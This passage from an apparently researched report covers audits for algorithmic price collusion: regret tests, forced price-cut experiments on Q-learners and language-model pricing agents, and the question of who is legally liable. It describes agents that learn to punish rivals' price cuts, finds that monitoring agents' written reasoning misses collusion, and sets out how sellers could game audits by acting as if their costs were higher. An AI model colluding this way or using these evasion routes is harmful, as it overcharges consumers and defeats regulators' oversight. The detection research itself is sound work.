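More specific screens test for signs that sellers are identifying themselves or signalling to each other. In 2013 the market monitor in Alberta warned that electricity companies might be marking their anonymous bids so that rivals could recognise them. Nazzini and Henderson report that a machine-learning program could identify the bidder with 86% accuracy on average. After the warning, companies appeared to randomise the decimals in their bids. The program's accuracy fell at first but recovered to 82% within three months. The companies may have found another way to mark their bids, but a company's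 power stations and costs could also leave a recognisable pattern even if it isn't trying to signal. The episode also shows that firms adapt once they know what a screen tests for.

### Bids that make no sense at any cost

Screens would be more useful if they could detect behaviour that competition can't explain, whatever the seller's costs. Sylvain Chassang, Kei Kawai, Jun Nakabayashi and Juan Ortner published such a test in 2022 for procurement auctions, in which firms bid for a contract and the lowest bid wins.

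Suppose a builder bid for 100 contracts and won 40, and in those 40 auctions the next-lowest bid was always at least 3% above its own. If it had bid 2% more every time, it would have won the same 40 contracts and received 2% more for each, whether its costs were high or low. A builder can't know its rivals' bids in advance, but over many auctions, one that is competing should notice that it could ask for a little more without losing work.

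Chassang and his co-authors found that few losing bids in Japanese public procurement came close to the winning one. Cartel members that have agreed to lose have a reason to leave such a gap, since bidding clearly above the chosen winner keeps them from winning by accident.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* notes that the test allows a firm's costs to change from one auction to the next, but requires every firm's bidding history. The test also depends on bidders having reasonably accurate beliefs about their chances of winning. A learning agent that had rarely tried higher bids might forgo the same profit by mistake, so the test can rule out well-informed competition without proving that the firms coordinated.

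### The regret audit

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* proposes a test that uses the records of only one seller. It treats a seller as non-collusive if its prices were close to the best responses to the demand it faced. The measure is calibrated regret, the gain available in hindsight from replacing each price the seller charged by a better one, price by price:

R(c) = max over σ of (1/T) Σ_t [ (σ(p_t) − c) x_t(σ(p_t)) − (p_t − c) x_t(p_t) ]

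Here T is the number of rounds, p_t is the price in round t, c is the seller's cost per unit, and x_t(p) is the quantity the seller would have sold in that round at price p. The replacement rule σ assigns one new price to each price the seller used, for instance "whenever the price was 0.66, charge 0.60 instead". The audit searches for the rule that would have raised average profit the most. A good pricing algorithm makes mistakes while it learns, but its calibrated regret should shrink towards zero over time.

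The paper illustrates its market model with two sellers whose costs are 0.10 and 0.20. One customer arrives in each round and values each seller's product at a random amount between 0 and 1. The two amounts are independent. She buys the product that leaves her with the larger gain, or neither if both cost more than they are worth to her. When seller 1 is the cheaper one, its chance of a sale is

(1 − p₂²)/2 + p₂ − p₁

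where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. The sellers would compete at about 0.50 and 0.55, and both earn more by colluding at about 0.60 and 0.66. At the collusive prices, seller 1 makes a sale in 34.2% of rounds and gains 0.50 from each, so its average profit is 0.171. If it cuts its price to 0.52 while seller 2 stays at 0.66, it makes a sale in 42.2% of rounds and gains 0.42 from each, for a profit of 0.177.

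| | Prices of sellers 1 and 2 | Seller 1's profit per round | Seller 2's profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 0.50 and 0.55 | 0.160 | 0.114 |
| Collusion | 0.60 and 0.66 | 0.171 | 0.120 |
| Seller 1 cuts its price alone | 0.52 and 0.66 | 0.177 | 0.108 |

Charging 0.52 would raise seller 1's profit from 0.171 to 0.177 a round, and no other price would earn it noticeably more, so its calibrated regret is about 0.006 a round. Seller 2 would also fail a strict enough audit, because it could raise its profit from 0.120 to 0.130 by cutting its price to 0.56 while seller 1 stayed at 0.60.

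### Why the audit goes price by price

A simpler audit would compare the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned, but the paper shows how a seller with private information could evade it. Suppose seller 1 can recognise customers who value both products at 0.50 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same price as seller 2.

Seller 1 then earns 0.020 a round from the customers it recognises and 0.158 from the rest, or 0.178 in total. The best single price would have earned it 0.177, so it has no regret by that standard. But it does have regret in the price-by-price comparison, because it would have earned more by undercutting seller 2 whenever it charged 0.66. Changing 0.66 to 0.52 and leaving 0.30 alone would have raised its profit to about 0.197.

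A seller can use information and still pass the comparison. A hotel can charge more on weekdays, and its prices can rise and fall with those of its rivals, as long as each price was about the best one for the days the hotel charged it. If every seller in a market passes, their prices form a correlated equilibrium, which means that the prices may move together but no seller can gain by replacing any of its own.

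### What the seller has to record

Nobody can observe what a seller would have sold at a price it didn't charge, so the audit has to estimate this. In each round, the seller logs the probability that its program would choose each price, the price it charged, and the amount it sold. It doesn't have to hand over its source code or its rivals' prices.

The estimate gives more weight to rare prices. Suppose the program charges 0.52 in a tenth of rounds, chosen at random, and sells 0.4 units on average when it does. The audit divides each of those sales figures by 0.1, which gives 4 on average, and enters zero for the other rounds. The average over all rounds is then 0.4, which matches average sales at that price. This works only if the program sometimes charges every price. A program that doesn't can add some random pricing. With ten possible prices, charging each at random in 0.5% of rounds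 would use 5% of rounds.

The audit adds a margin to the estimated regret to allow for error. A seller that hasn't experimented enough gets a wide margin and fails, even if it competed honestly. Narrowing the margin seems to require a lot of data. If a seller has ten possible prices, none above 1, and charges each in at least 0.5% of rounds, the paper's formula gives about 670 billion rounds for a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence. A seller that chose its prices completely at random would still need about two billion. Even a margin of 0.01 is wider than seller 1's regret of 0.006.

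The formula guarantees accuracy in the worst case, so real markets may need far less data. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* lists developing a test that needs fewer rounds as a natural next step. Until someone produces one, the audit seems better suited to sellers with very many transactions than to a hotel or a petrol station.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) removes the requirement that a seller try every price, since a seller may prefer 2.99 to 3.00 or know that some prices would be foolish. For prices the seller never charged, the refined audit assumes the sales that would make the seller's regret highest while remaining consistent with the data.

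Suppose seller 1 has charged only 0.50 and 0.60 against a rival at 0.66, and sold in 44% of rounds at the lower price and 34% at the higher. Sales fall as the price rises, so at 0.55 it could have sold in at most 44% of rounds. The audit would therefore allow for a profit of up to 0.199 at that price, although the true figure is 0.176. The seller can skip prices, but wide gaps between the prices it charges make the audit harder to pass.

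The refinement gives another reason to compare price by price. It constructs a market in which one seller manipulates a learner that aims only to match the best single price. Both sellers charge high prices for a substantial share of rounds and earn more than they would in any correlated equilibrium. Neither has private information about customers or regret measured against the best single price.

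### One seller at a time

The formula for calibrated regret does not include rivals' prices. Rivals affect it only by changing how much the seller could have sold. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* treats this as essential, because a seller should be able to stay within the law whatever its competitors do. An audit that judged the whole market could fail an honest seller because of its rivals' behavior.

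But looking at one seller can also put the blame in the wrong place. In Brown and MacKay's model, a fast shop's software always sets its price 0.50 below a slow shop's. The slow shop charges 5.75 and the fast one 5.25. If the audit holds the fast shop's price fixed, the slow shop could have earned about 4.1 more a day by charging 4.31, while the fast shop's regret is only about 1.3. The audit correctly shows that this market isn't competitive, but it puts more of the blame on the slow shop, which is only doing its best against a rule the fast shop chose.

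*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* accepts this kind of result. It treats a program as problematic if the program sets high prices because of how its rivals are likely to react to a price cut, so the slow shop's excuse would fail. This standard is stricter than American or European law, which lets a seller take those likely reactions into account.

Failing the audit doesn't prove collusion, as the paper acknowledges. Hansen and colleagues' sellers would fail because they misjudge their customers. Language-model agents that lose money by pricing above the monopoly level would fail too. A regulator concerned with high prices might accept a failed audit as enough, but one that has to prove an agreement would still have most of its case to make.

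Passing a test for collusion is also limited evidence that firms are competing. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, point out that tests that use only one firm's prices cannot detect dependence between firms.

### The cost that nobody can see

The auditor usually doesn't know what a unit costs the seller. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* therefore has the auditor set a range of plausible costs and use whichever cost in that range gives the lowest regret. A seller passes if its prices would be competitive under at least one of those costs.

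This can let a colluding seller pass the audit. In the two-seller example, seller 1's price of 0.60 is too high for its true cost of 0.10, but it would be the best response to seller 2's price of 0.66 if seller 1's cost were 0.26. Seller 1 therefore passes if the auditor's range of possible costs includes 0.26. For seller 2 to pass, the range would have to include about 0.38, although its true cost is 0.20. Two sellers could agree to behave as if their costs were this high, and their logs would look like those of honest but less efficient firms. The paper also mentions a second loophole, in which sellers ignore information that would have led them to charge less.

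The refinement tested the problem on Q-learners that had settled on high prices. These agents used their true costs and were not designed to act as if their costs were higher. The audit correctly found high regret when the auditor had a narrow, accurate cost range, but when the range extended far above the true cost, the regret looked low and the agents passed.

According to the refinement, an auditor who knows little about costs can't rely on a simple pass or fail, and must also investigate what costs are reasonable in that market. Invoices may settle this for a shop that resells books. Reasonable costs are harder to establish for a hotel, where the cost of letting a room tonight includes the lost chance of letting it to someone else for more.

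## What can tests on the agents themselves show?

A regret audit uses records of what a seller charged and sold, so it can't show how the seller would have reacted to a price cut that never happened. When a pricing program sets the prices, that strategy is stored in a file rather than in a human manager's head. Harrington proposes that investigators read the program's code, or feed the program made-up prices and record how it responds.

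### Reading the program and running it

Harrington divides a pricing program that learns into two parts. A pricing rule sets a price for every situation the program can tell apart, and a learning rule revises the pricing rule as profits come in. The learning rule alone reveals little about which pricing rule will result. Den Boer and colleagues ran the same code for all 1,000 pairs of sellers, yet some pairs learned to punish price cuts while others always charged the low price. An investigator therefore needs the pricing rule as it stood at the time, which means the code plus everything the program had learned.

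For a small Q-learner, this rule is easy to read. In the two-price market from the first section, suppose a shop's table of estimates looks like this:

| Yesterday's prices | Estimate for charging 6 | Estimate for charging 4 | Price today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shops charged 6 | 720 | 648 | 6 |
| Anything else | 632 | 640 | 4 |

The shop picks the price with the higher estimate, which produces the unforgiving rule from the first section. Calvano and colleagues' sellers could distinguish 225 situations, which is still few enough for an investigator to list every reaction on a few pages.

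This doesn't work for a language model. In Tran and Yu's main pricing set-up, an agent receives both sellers' prices from the last 30 periods. Even if each price could take only 15 values, there would be more than 10^70 possible histories. The pricing rule is spread over hundreds of millions of parameters or more, none of which stores the price for a particular situation. An investigator has to run the model and can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs.

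An investigator who tries only one input could draw the wrong conclusion about an agent. Tran and Yu trained a small language model against a scripted rival that kept undercutting it, and inserted price wars into the training so that the model would learn to respond to undercutting with a price war. They repeated this four times and tested each trained agent against a copy of itself. In one case, a 20% cut set off a price war in period 3, but in period 51 the other agent only followed the cut. In two other cases, a 20% cut from the monopoly price of 1.92 set off a war, but the same cut from 2.00 did not.

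### Copying a running market

Tests can sensibly start from the situation the agents are actually in. Calvano and colleagues did this when they forced a price cut on sellers that had settled. The experiment needs more care with language models because they choose their answers partly at random, so a rival's price might have changed even without the cut.

Tran and Yu therefore stop a simulated market and copy all of it, including both agents, their price history, their notes and the random numbers that will influence their next choices. In one copy they force an agent to lower its price for a single period, then they let both copies continue. Since the random draws are the same, any difference between the copies should come from the price cut.

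In the example, both sellers charge 1.81 until one is forced to cut its price to 1.63. If its rival charges 1.63 in the next period but still charges 1.81 in the untouched copy, the rival has matched the whole cut and its response is 1. A response of 0 means it ignored the cut.

A rival that only best-responds would lower its price by about 0.08 here, or 0.43 times the cut, which is near the top of the range given in the first section. The audit counts a response as punishment only if it is clearly larger than this best response.

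The table shows what the forced seller earns if it returns to 1.81 after one period and the rival reacts for only one period. The profits come from the demand formula.

| Rival's response | Rival's next price | Forced seller's profit during the cut | Its profit in the next period | Overall gain, in periods of competitive profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the cut) | 1.81 | 0.367 | 0.328 | +0.18 |
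| 0.43 (ordinary best response) | 1.73 | 0.367 | 0.286 | 0.00 |
| 1 (follows in full) | 1.63 | 0.367 | 0.230 | −0.24 |

Without the cut, the seller would have earned 0.328 in both periods. An ordinary best response is enough to eliminate the gain, so an unprofitable cut by itself is weak evidence of punishment. Tran and Yu look at both the response and the gain, and give more weight to the response when the two are hard to separate.

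### Testing the test

Tran and Yu include checks for some of the ways an audit like this could go wrong. One is a placebo, an agent that has no reason to collude because its instructions tell it to maximise only the current period's profit. Qwen3-32B, a freely available language model, reacted to a price cut more strongly than a best response would require, which looked like punishment. But the placebo version of the same model reacted just as strongly, so the reaction was evidently a habit rather than an attempt to protect future profits.

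Another check multiplies every price and cost by ten, as if the market had switched to a currency worth a tenth as much. The sellers face the same choices as before, so a real strategy should charge ten times as much. One small model, trained against copies of itself, charged 1.50 when its cost was 1, close to the competitive price of 1.47. After the change, its cost was 10 and the competitive price was 14.73, but it charged 10.50. It had learned to add half a unit to its cost, which gave a nearly competitive price only because of the original currency.

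Tran and Yu also ran the audit on agents they knew would punish. Q-learners answered a price cut with one 1.3 times as large, and the first cut lost money. A language model told to hold the monopoly price and punish any departure answered with a cut 1.72 times as large. The audit missed one group told to punish. These agents traded an asset and could see only the total of everyone's orders, so random orders kept setting off their punishments and a real deviation made no measurable difference. Finding no punishment is therefore weaker evidence that agents don't punish when deviations are hard for them to see.

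The researchers also forced price increases. In this run, Q-learners lowered their prices by 1.27 times the size of a rival's cut and by 1.26 times the size of a rival's increase, even though the increase had sent them customers. They seem to react to any departure from the prices they have learned, so "punishment for undercutting" is too specific a description. Their reaction does still make undercutting unprofitable.

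### Same prices, different reactions

The clearest result comes from two agents that Tran and Yu trained from the same small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. One trained against a rival that always copied its last price. The other trained against a rival that undercut the monopoly price in about half of all periods. Each agent then shared a market with a copy of itself:

| | Trained against a rival that copied its price | Trained against a rival that undercut |
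|---|---|---|
| Price | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Profit, as a multiple of competitive profit | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| Response to a 10% cut | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gain from the cut, in periods of competitive profit | +0.39 | −0.18 |

Both pairs earned nearly as much as a perfect cartel, and their price charts looked the same. The agent in the first column had learned not to cut its price, because its training rival always matched cuts. But that rival never cut first, so the agent had no practice at responding to a cut and ignored one when a rival made it. The agent in the second column had learned to match cuts because matching immediately brought more profit. Nobody had trained it to protect a cartel, and its matching did so only because its new rival was a copy of itself.

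When Tran and Yu put one agent of each kind in the same market, the audit identified the second agent as the one deterring price cuts. It matched the first agent's cut in full, whereas the first agent did not respond when the second cut its price.

The second column comes from a single training run, and the result was not reliable. Of nine runs against the undercutting rival, seven produced pairs with high prices, and a 10% cut lost money in only four of these. Where Tran and Yu tested several sizes of cut, cuts of up to 5% were profitable even though the rival matched them, and cuts of 20% lost money.

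Punishment was rarer among models that received only a prompt. Of nine such models in the pricing game, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with its reasoning set to high, punished. When a rival cut its price by 10%, GPT-5.2 matched the full cut, while a best-responding seller would have matched only 0.37 of it. Yet it reached steady, cartel-like prices in only two of eight runs, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. The audit didn't include any strong models from other companies, so it can't show how common punishment is among current agents.

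These results also weaken the evidence that Fish and colleagues drew from how an agent's price moves with its rival's previous price. Tran and Yu instructed a smaller OpenAI model to care only about the current period, which gave it no reason to punish a rival, yet the effect was 0.21, twice the figure for GPT-4 with the profit prompt. For the two pairs at 2.00, the method can't produce a useful estimate because their prices hardly ever move.

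The audit can also support explanations that don't involve punishment. Q-learning traders moved 86% of the way from competitive to cartel trading, but when one deviated, its rivals didn't react and it profited. One would expect this from the learning bias that Dou and colleagues described, in which traders give up on large orders after bad luck. A clean result means only that no agent punished a deviation. Agents that can't see their rivals' prices will always get a clean result, however much they charge.

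### Subtracting the ordinary response

Comparing a single response with a best response works well if the reaction is short. But both prices often stay low for a while, and the rival's later prices may just be its best response to a seller that hasn't yet raised its price again. Arslan and colleagues correct for this over the whole episode. They force a seller to undercut its rival by four price steps, then add up how far the rival's price stays below its level in a copy of the simulation without the forced cut, over 25 rounds. From this total they subtract the total for a best-responding seller facing the same sequence of prices.

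Suppose a shop in the toy market cuts its price by 1.00 and the next day is still 0.50 below its old price. Its rival responds by pricing 0.50 and then 0.25 below its own old price, a total of 0.75. A best-responding shop lowers its price by a quarter of any cut, so it would have priced 0.25 and then 0.125 below, a total of 0.375, which means half of the apparent punishment was an ordinary best response.

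In three of the four experimental set-ups where agents could see their rival's price, ordinary best responses accounted for between 48% and 71% of the measured reaction. In the fourth, they accounted for more than 100% of it, so the score was negative after the correction.

Those percentages are probably too high. The agents recorded their rival's price only in broad bands, and 43% of the forced cuts stayed within one band, so the rival could not detect them. The correction still subtracted a best response in these cases. When Arslan and colleagues excluded these cuts, the share in the first three set-ups fell to between 32% and 50%. The method can also understate real punishment, because a rival that punishes keeps the other seller's price down for longer, which increases the amount subtracted.

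Arslan and colleagues point out that a defendant could cite their correction to argue that its reactions to rivals are no evidence of coordination. That would be a fair defence for many agents, but it would be much less help to a seller that responds to a rival's price cut with one 1.3 times as large.

### Comparing behaviour after a cut and after cooperation

Sivachandran and Paleja measure something simpler: how differently an agent behaves depending on whether its rival has just cooperated or just cut its price. They use the total variation distance,

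½ Σ |P(a after a cut) − P(a after cooperation)|

where P is the probability that the agent chooses price a, and the sum runs over all its prices. Suppose a shop charges 6 on 90% of the days after its rival cooperates and 4 on the other 10%. After a cut, it charges 6 on 20% of days and 4 on 80%. The distance is ½ (0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7. It is 0 for a shop that behaves the same in both cases and 1 for a shop that never charges the same price in both.

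Sivachandran and Paleja proved that in a two-player game, any equilibrium that relies on punishment has a distance above a minimum that depends on the payoffs and on how much the players value the future. An agent that always charges the competitive price has a distance of 0. They designed the measure as a penalty for training, but an auditor could also compute it. Ordinary records would be sufficient if the rival's price has varied enough.

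As a test for collusion, the measure would flag too many sellers. In the toy market, a shop that only best-responds charges 4.50 when its rival charges 6 and 4.25 when its rival charges 5. Because these prices differ, the distance is 1, the same as for a shop that follows the unforgiving rule. The measure counts how often an agent's price changes, not by how much, so it can't distinguish punishment from an ordinary best response.

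The score also depends on what counts as a cut. In the pricing experiments, a cut was any price below the median of recent prices, so a seller that passed on lower costs to its customers could count as cheating. A low score is more informative than a high one. An auditor could use the measure to set aside agents that hardly react to their rivals, then run forced cuts on the rest.

### What agents write about price wars

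Language-model agents often leave notes, and reading these would take an authority much less work than copying a market. In Tran and Yu's pricing experiments, price wars or retaliation came up in 46% of GPT-5.2's responses and in up to 16% of those from freely available models. Of these agents, only GPT-5.2 retaliated when a rival cut its price. An authority that relied on the notes would have accused several agents that never retaliated.

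It would also have missed some that did, because Q-learners write nothing and the small model that had learned to match cuts kept no notes. Tran and Yu also cite Dohun Lee and Hyunwoo Park, who found that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses collusion.

GPT-5.2's notes look incriminating. In a run where both sellers had settled at a price of $1.81, one agent wrote in its plan that it aimed at "preserving the stable $1.81 focal equilibrium". Tran and Yu rebuilt that market with the same prices and notes, then forced six price cuts. The rival matched each one in full. They then told the agents to count only the current period's profit, kept the notes, and forced four more cuts. This time the rival matched only 40% of a cut on average, about what a best response would be.

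The same notes therefore accompanied punishment in one case and ordinary competition in the other. This evidence comes from a single market with a handful of cuts, but it shows why a written plan needs testing. Notes can still affect prices, as Fish and colleagues found when they replaced agents' plans. Notes are probably most useful to an investigator for choosing which reactions to test first.

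Messages between agents raise a similar problem. Tran and Yu gave Qwen3-8B traders a channel for short messages. In about 80% of the messages they analysed, the traders proposed acting together, for example by coordinating their purchases. None of the messages contained a threat, and no trader reacted when another deviated. The messages had not produced a working cartel, but a court might still take an interest in them because courts look for communication.

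### What an authority would need

To copy an agent properly, an authority would need the model, the prompt, the agent's notes and price history, and settings such as how much randomness goes into its answers. Small omissions can matter. When Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompt, 12 of 19 trained agents charged 1.34 in at least 90% of periods. The same agents had charged 2.00 without the line.

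An agent that runs on a supplier's servers is harder to copy. Tran and Yu measured this by running two copies of a trading market without forcing any deviation. With models run on their own machines, the copies gave identical answers in 94–98% of cases. With an OpenAI model available only over the internet, the figure was 23–45%, because the company doesn't guarantee that the same random seed will produce the same answer. This makes the results noisier without biasing them, so an authority would need to repeat the test more times. It would also need the right version of the model, which the supplier may have replaced by the time a case begins.

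An authority that had only one seller's agent could still feed it a rival's price cut and record its response. To judge that response, the authority would have to estimate demand to work out how a best-responding seller would react. A rough estimate may be enough if the agent cuts its own price by 1.3 times as much as the rival did, but it wouldn't be enough if the agent cuts by half as much.

If an agent can't be copied at all, Tran and Yu suggest testing it in a replica of its market, or forcing deviations in some markets and comparing those markets with similar ones. Either would give less precise results.

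### When the agent has kept learning

Even a perfect copy shows only how the agent behaved when the copy was made. Tran and Yu took one of the agents that had learned to match price cuts and trained it for another 50 rounds against copies of itself. It still charged 2.00 and matched a cut at once, but the lower prices no longer lasted as long. Before the extra training, whoever cut the price by 10% lost 0.18 of a period's competitive profit, but afterwards they gained 0.08. An authority that obtained its copy after this training would have concluded that the agent wasn't enforcing the high price, although it had done so earlier, and could not have detected the change from the price alone.

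Saved copies from the period under investigation would solve part of this problem. The rest arises because the tests usually switch learning off. An agent that is still learning may react differently to a price cut, because every cut, including a forced one, gives it new data to learn from. Arslan and colleagues also remove the agents' random experiments, so their test shows each agent's preferred prices, which can differ slightly from the prices it would charge in practice.

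Borderline results may change when a test is repeated. In one of Tran and Yu's trained pairs, a 10% cut lost 0.08 in the main audit and gained 0.10 in a second run, a difference that could be due to chance. Arslan and colleagues report that their corrected score can change sign when the experiment is run on another machine with different random seeds. An authority would have stronger cases if it brought only those in which the reaction was large and appeared in repeated tests.

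A firm could also design its agent to pass these tests. Tran and Yu acknowledge that one-period tests might miss a strategy that punishes only large or persistent price cuts. An auditor can respond by varying the size, length and timing of the forced cuts without disclosing them to the firm in advance.

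## Who is responsible when nobody agreed to anything?

Tests like those in the last section can show that a seller's agent keeps prices high, but not who is responsible. The four main candidates are the operator that deployed the agent, the supplier whose model several rivals use, the developer who chose how the agent learns, and the platform that decides which sellers compete with each other. One company can fill several of these roles. The law firm Wiggin reports that Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together four regulators, expects interactions between agents to make responsibility harder to establish.

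### The operator

In its 2023 guidelines on horizontal cooperation, the European Commission compares a pricing algorithm to an employee or outside consultant working under a firm's direction or control. A firm that takes part in an illegal pricing practice therefore can't escape liability by arguing that software set its prices. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) makes the same comparison for consumer law, and adds that the business is responsible even if another company designed or supplied the agent.

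In consumer law, attributing an agent's act to the business is nearly enough, because misleading a customer about a refund breaks the rules by itself. Article 101 also requires an agreement or a concerted practice. Suppose a shop's agent watches its rival's public prices and learns to stay at 6. Treating this as the manager's own conduct doesn't make it unlawful, because the two shops still had no contact. According to *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023), the legal scholar Mehra named this problem the "agreement gap" in 2016.

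*Algorithmic Collusion: Corporate Accountability and the Application of Art. 101 TFEU* separates programs under human control from autonomous ones. The Commission's comparison fits the first kind better, since nobody directs a learning agent's individual prices. In *Agentic AI*, a law-firm commentary from April 2026, Prompers, Ford and colleagues expect authorities to ask whether a firm could reasonably have predicted or prevented its algorithm's behaviour. An operator controls the agent's objective, prompt and data, decides whether a person reviews its prices, and knows its own margins. But the operator normally can't see its rivals' programs, so it may notice higher profits without being able to tell that coordination caused them.

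### What a prompt can prove

A prompt contains the operator's own instructions, so it can be good evidence of intent. An order to punish one particular rival's price cuts would reveal a plan, though not an agreement. Most prompts will be blander. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, had two language-model firms choose how much of two products to make. One prompt told them to dominate the market with aggressive tactics, and the other told them to be efficient. The firms told to be efficient had split the market after two rounds, while those told to dominate took five rounds to specialise partially. Each version ran for only ten rounds, so this is weak evidence about speed, but it shows that an investigator could read a harmless prompt and miss that the firms had divided the market.

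What the operator left out of the prompt may matter too. The CMA suggests that firms consider adding explicit anti-collusion constraints when language models help to set prices. A firm that leaves them out skips an easy precaution, though the effect of adding them is hard to predict. The instruction that made Keppo and colleagues' patient agents price far too low led agents with less data to price at 1.44, close to the competitive price.

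The agents' own notes are weaker evidence. In Lee's markets, some form of the word "collude" appeared in the notes for 34% of DeepSeek's pricing decisions, more than for any other model, although DeepSeek sellers on their own charged the lowest prices. Lee and Park (2026) found in *Faithful yet Collusive* that the most collusive of their nine models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stated cooperative intentions openly and priced accordingly. The open-weight models never used cooperative language, yet one, Mistral 7B, earned slightly more than the competitive profit. Lee and Park warn that price data may not identify the responsible agent either.

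An agent's notes also don't record its manager's thoughts, so they reveal little about the firm's intent until somebody at the firm reads them. From that day they are evidence of what the firm knew, and a log of who opened the file could establish the date.

### The supplier

Under EU law, a company can be liable even if it doesn't compete in the market. According to the European Commission, a third party that passes on rivals' sensitive information may be liable if it intended to contribute to their common objectives and either knew of their conduct or could foresee it and accepted the risk. The CMA likewise warns pricing consultants against giving rivals recommendations based on confidential information from each of them.

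The sellers' own liability depends on a similar test. In *VM Remonts* (2016), a consultant had used one food supplier's draft bid to write the bids of two rivals. The EU's Court of Justice held that a firm is liable for what an independent consultant does if it knew of its rivals' anticompetitive aims and meant to contribute to them, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the conduct and accepted the risk. The Commission applies the same reasoning to information that passes through a shared algorithm.

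These tests assume that the rivals share information or a common plan. A supplier that keeps its customers' data separate passes no information between them, and if the customers have no common objective, the supplier can't intend to contribute to one. *Algorithmic collusion: A critical review* (2021) finds a gap in liability even where a shared program does coordinate prices. If the sellers don't know about the coordination, they have no agreement with the supplier, and everyone may escape liability unless the sellers could reasonably have foreseen it.

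Responsibility can depend on how customers use the product. The Commission considers that a seller who enters a rule such as "match the lowest price on this platform plus 5%" into a shared tool is likely to fall under Article 101, even without an explicit agreement. The same rule in a private program would look like ordinary adaptation to rivals. An investigator would need the tool's configuration history to distinguish the two cases.

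Each published experiment makes it harder for a supplier to argue that nobody could have expected its agents to keep prices up. But a foreseeable outcome can still be lawful, so the experiments help establish responsibility only where the law already prohibits the conduct.

### When rivals buy the same model

Rivals that use the same model can act alike even if they exchange no data. Suppose two shops use different software, and each overcharges on 10% of days, independently of the other. Both are overpriced at once on only 1% of days. Now suppose both shops switch to the same better model, which makes them overcharge on 8% of days, but on the same days. Each shop makes fewer mistakes, but customers find both overpriced on 8% of days instead of 1%.

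In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm. According to the summary of their result in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), welfare can fall even if the algorithm is better than every alternative each decision-maker had, because they all make the same errors.

Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at test questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Two closely related Meta models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Across 349 models on one leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for pairs from the same company and 7.6 points higher for pairs with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, so rivals that buy the best models from different suppliers may still make many of the same mistakes.

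Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because every model is prone to certain wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's agreement with how often other models choose the same wrong answer. An investigator makes the same kind of correction by subtracting shared costs before comparing two shops' prices.

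*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes similarity that agents have by default from similarity they adopt because it is rewarded. Language models were very good at choosing the same action when rewarded for it, but worse than people at staying different when difference was rewarded. To apply this distinction, an investigator could reward copies of the agents for charging different prices. If their prices still matched, a shared habit would be a more likely explanation than coordination.

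All of Lee's Gemini sellers chose an opening price of 3.00, a clear case of a shared habit. No operator had asked for that price, and the supplier could have discovered the habit with a few test runs. The supplier may also know which competing firms use the model, while the firms themselves may not.

### The developer and the platform

A developer decides what the agent counts as success, what it remembers and which estimates it updates. These choices affect how likely high prices are, but they don't determine the outcome, since the same code can produce sellers that punish price cuts or sellers that compete.

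Test reports would be the best evidence of what the developer knew. Suppose it tests two versions of its agent, each against copies of itself. They score 0.1 and 0.7 on the profit index, and the developer releases the second because it earns more. The reports would show that it had reason to suspect the extra profit came from coordination. A developer that tested its agent only against rivals with fixed prices might not know. According to *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, Harrington would ban outright any design that facilitates collusion, which would make the developer's knowledge much less important.

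The platform often sees more than anyone else, including every seller's prices. It also decides which sellers face each other, and in Arslan and colleagues' experiment, keeping the same sellers together raised profits. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* found that language-model agents in a simulated freight market made very similar choices on the first day. Whether their choices stayed similar depended on the market's institutions, because prices, capacities and ratings responded to what the agents did. A platform's rules can therefore help cause coordination among agents it didn't build.

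In the Commission's view, a platform can be liable as a hub if it helps its users exchange information to secure certain prices, or if it uses technical measures to stop them offering discounts, as in *Eturas*. A platform that pairs sellers in a way that happens to soften competition does neither of these things. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso (2026) on platforms and sellers that separately learn complementary ways to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, which harms consumers without any agreement. If a platform had tested two pairing rules and kept the one that brought in more commission, its experiment records might show whether it knew that prices had also risen.

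### If one seller had competed

Courts often ask whether the harm would have occurred without the defendant's conduct. This test is hard to apply to coordination because the effect of one seller's program depends on what the other sellers' programs do.

The toy market from the first section now has a third shop. Shops A, B and C each sell 12 − 2p + r units a day, where p is the shop's own price and r is the average of its two rivals' prices. The competitive price is still 4 and the monopoly price is still 6. A always charges 6. B and C start at 4, and each then charges the higher of its two rivals' prices from the day before, so from the second day all three charge 6. Each shop then sells 6 units a day at 2 above the competitive price, so customers overpay by 36 a day in total.

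We can measure a shop's contribution by replacing its program with a competitive benchmark, which starts at a price of 4 and then always charges the best response to its rivals' latest prices. The table shows where prices settle.

| Program replaced | Prices at A, B and C | Daily overcharge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 6, 6 | 36 |
| A, from the first day | 4, 4, 4 | 0 |
| B, from the first day | 6, 4.50, 6 | 25.50 |
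| B and C, from the first day | 6, 4.29, 4.29 | 13.47 |
| A, once all three charge 6 | 4.50, 6, 6 | 25.50 |

Replacing A from the start removes the whole overcharge of 36, while replacing either B or C removes 10.50. The three amounts add up to 57, more than the customers lost. Replacing A once all three shops charge 6 removes only 10.50, because B and C now copy each other and the high prices A started no longer depend on it.

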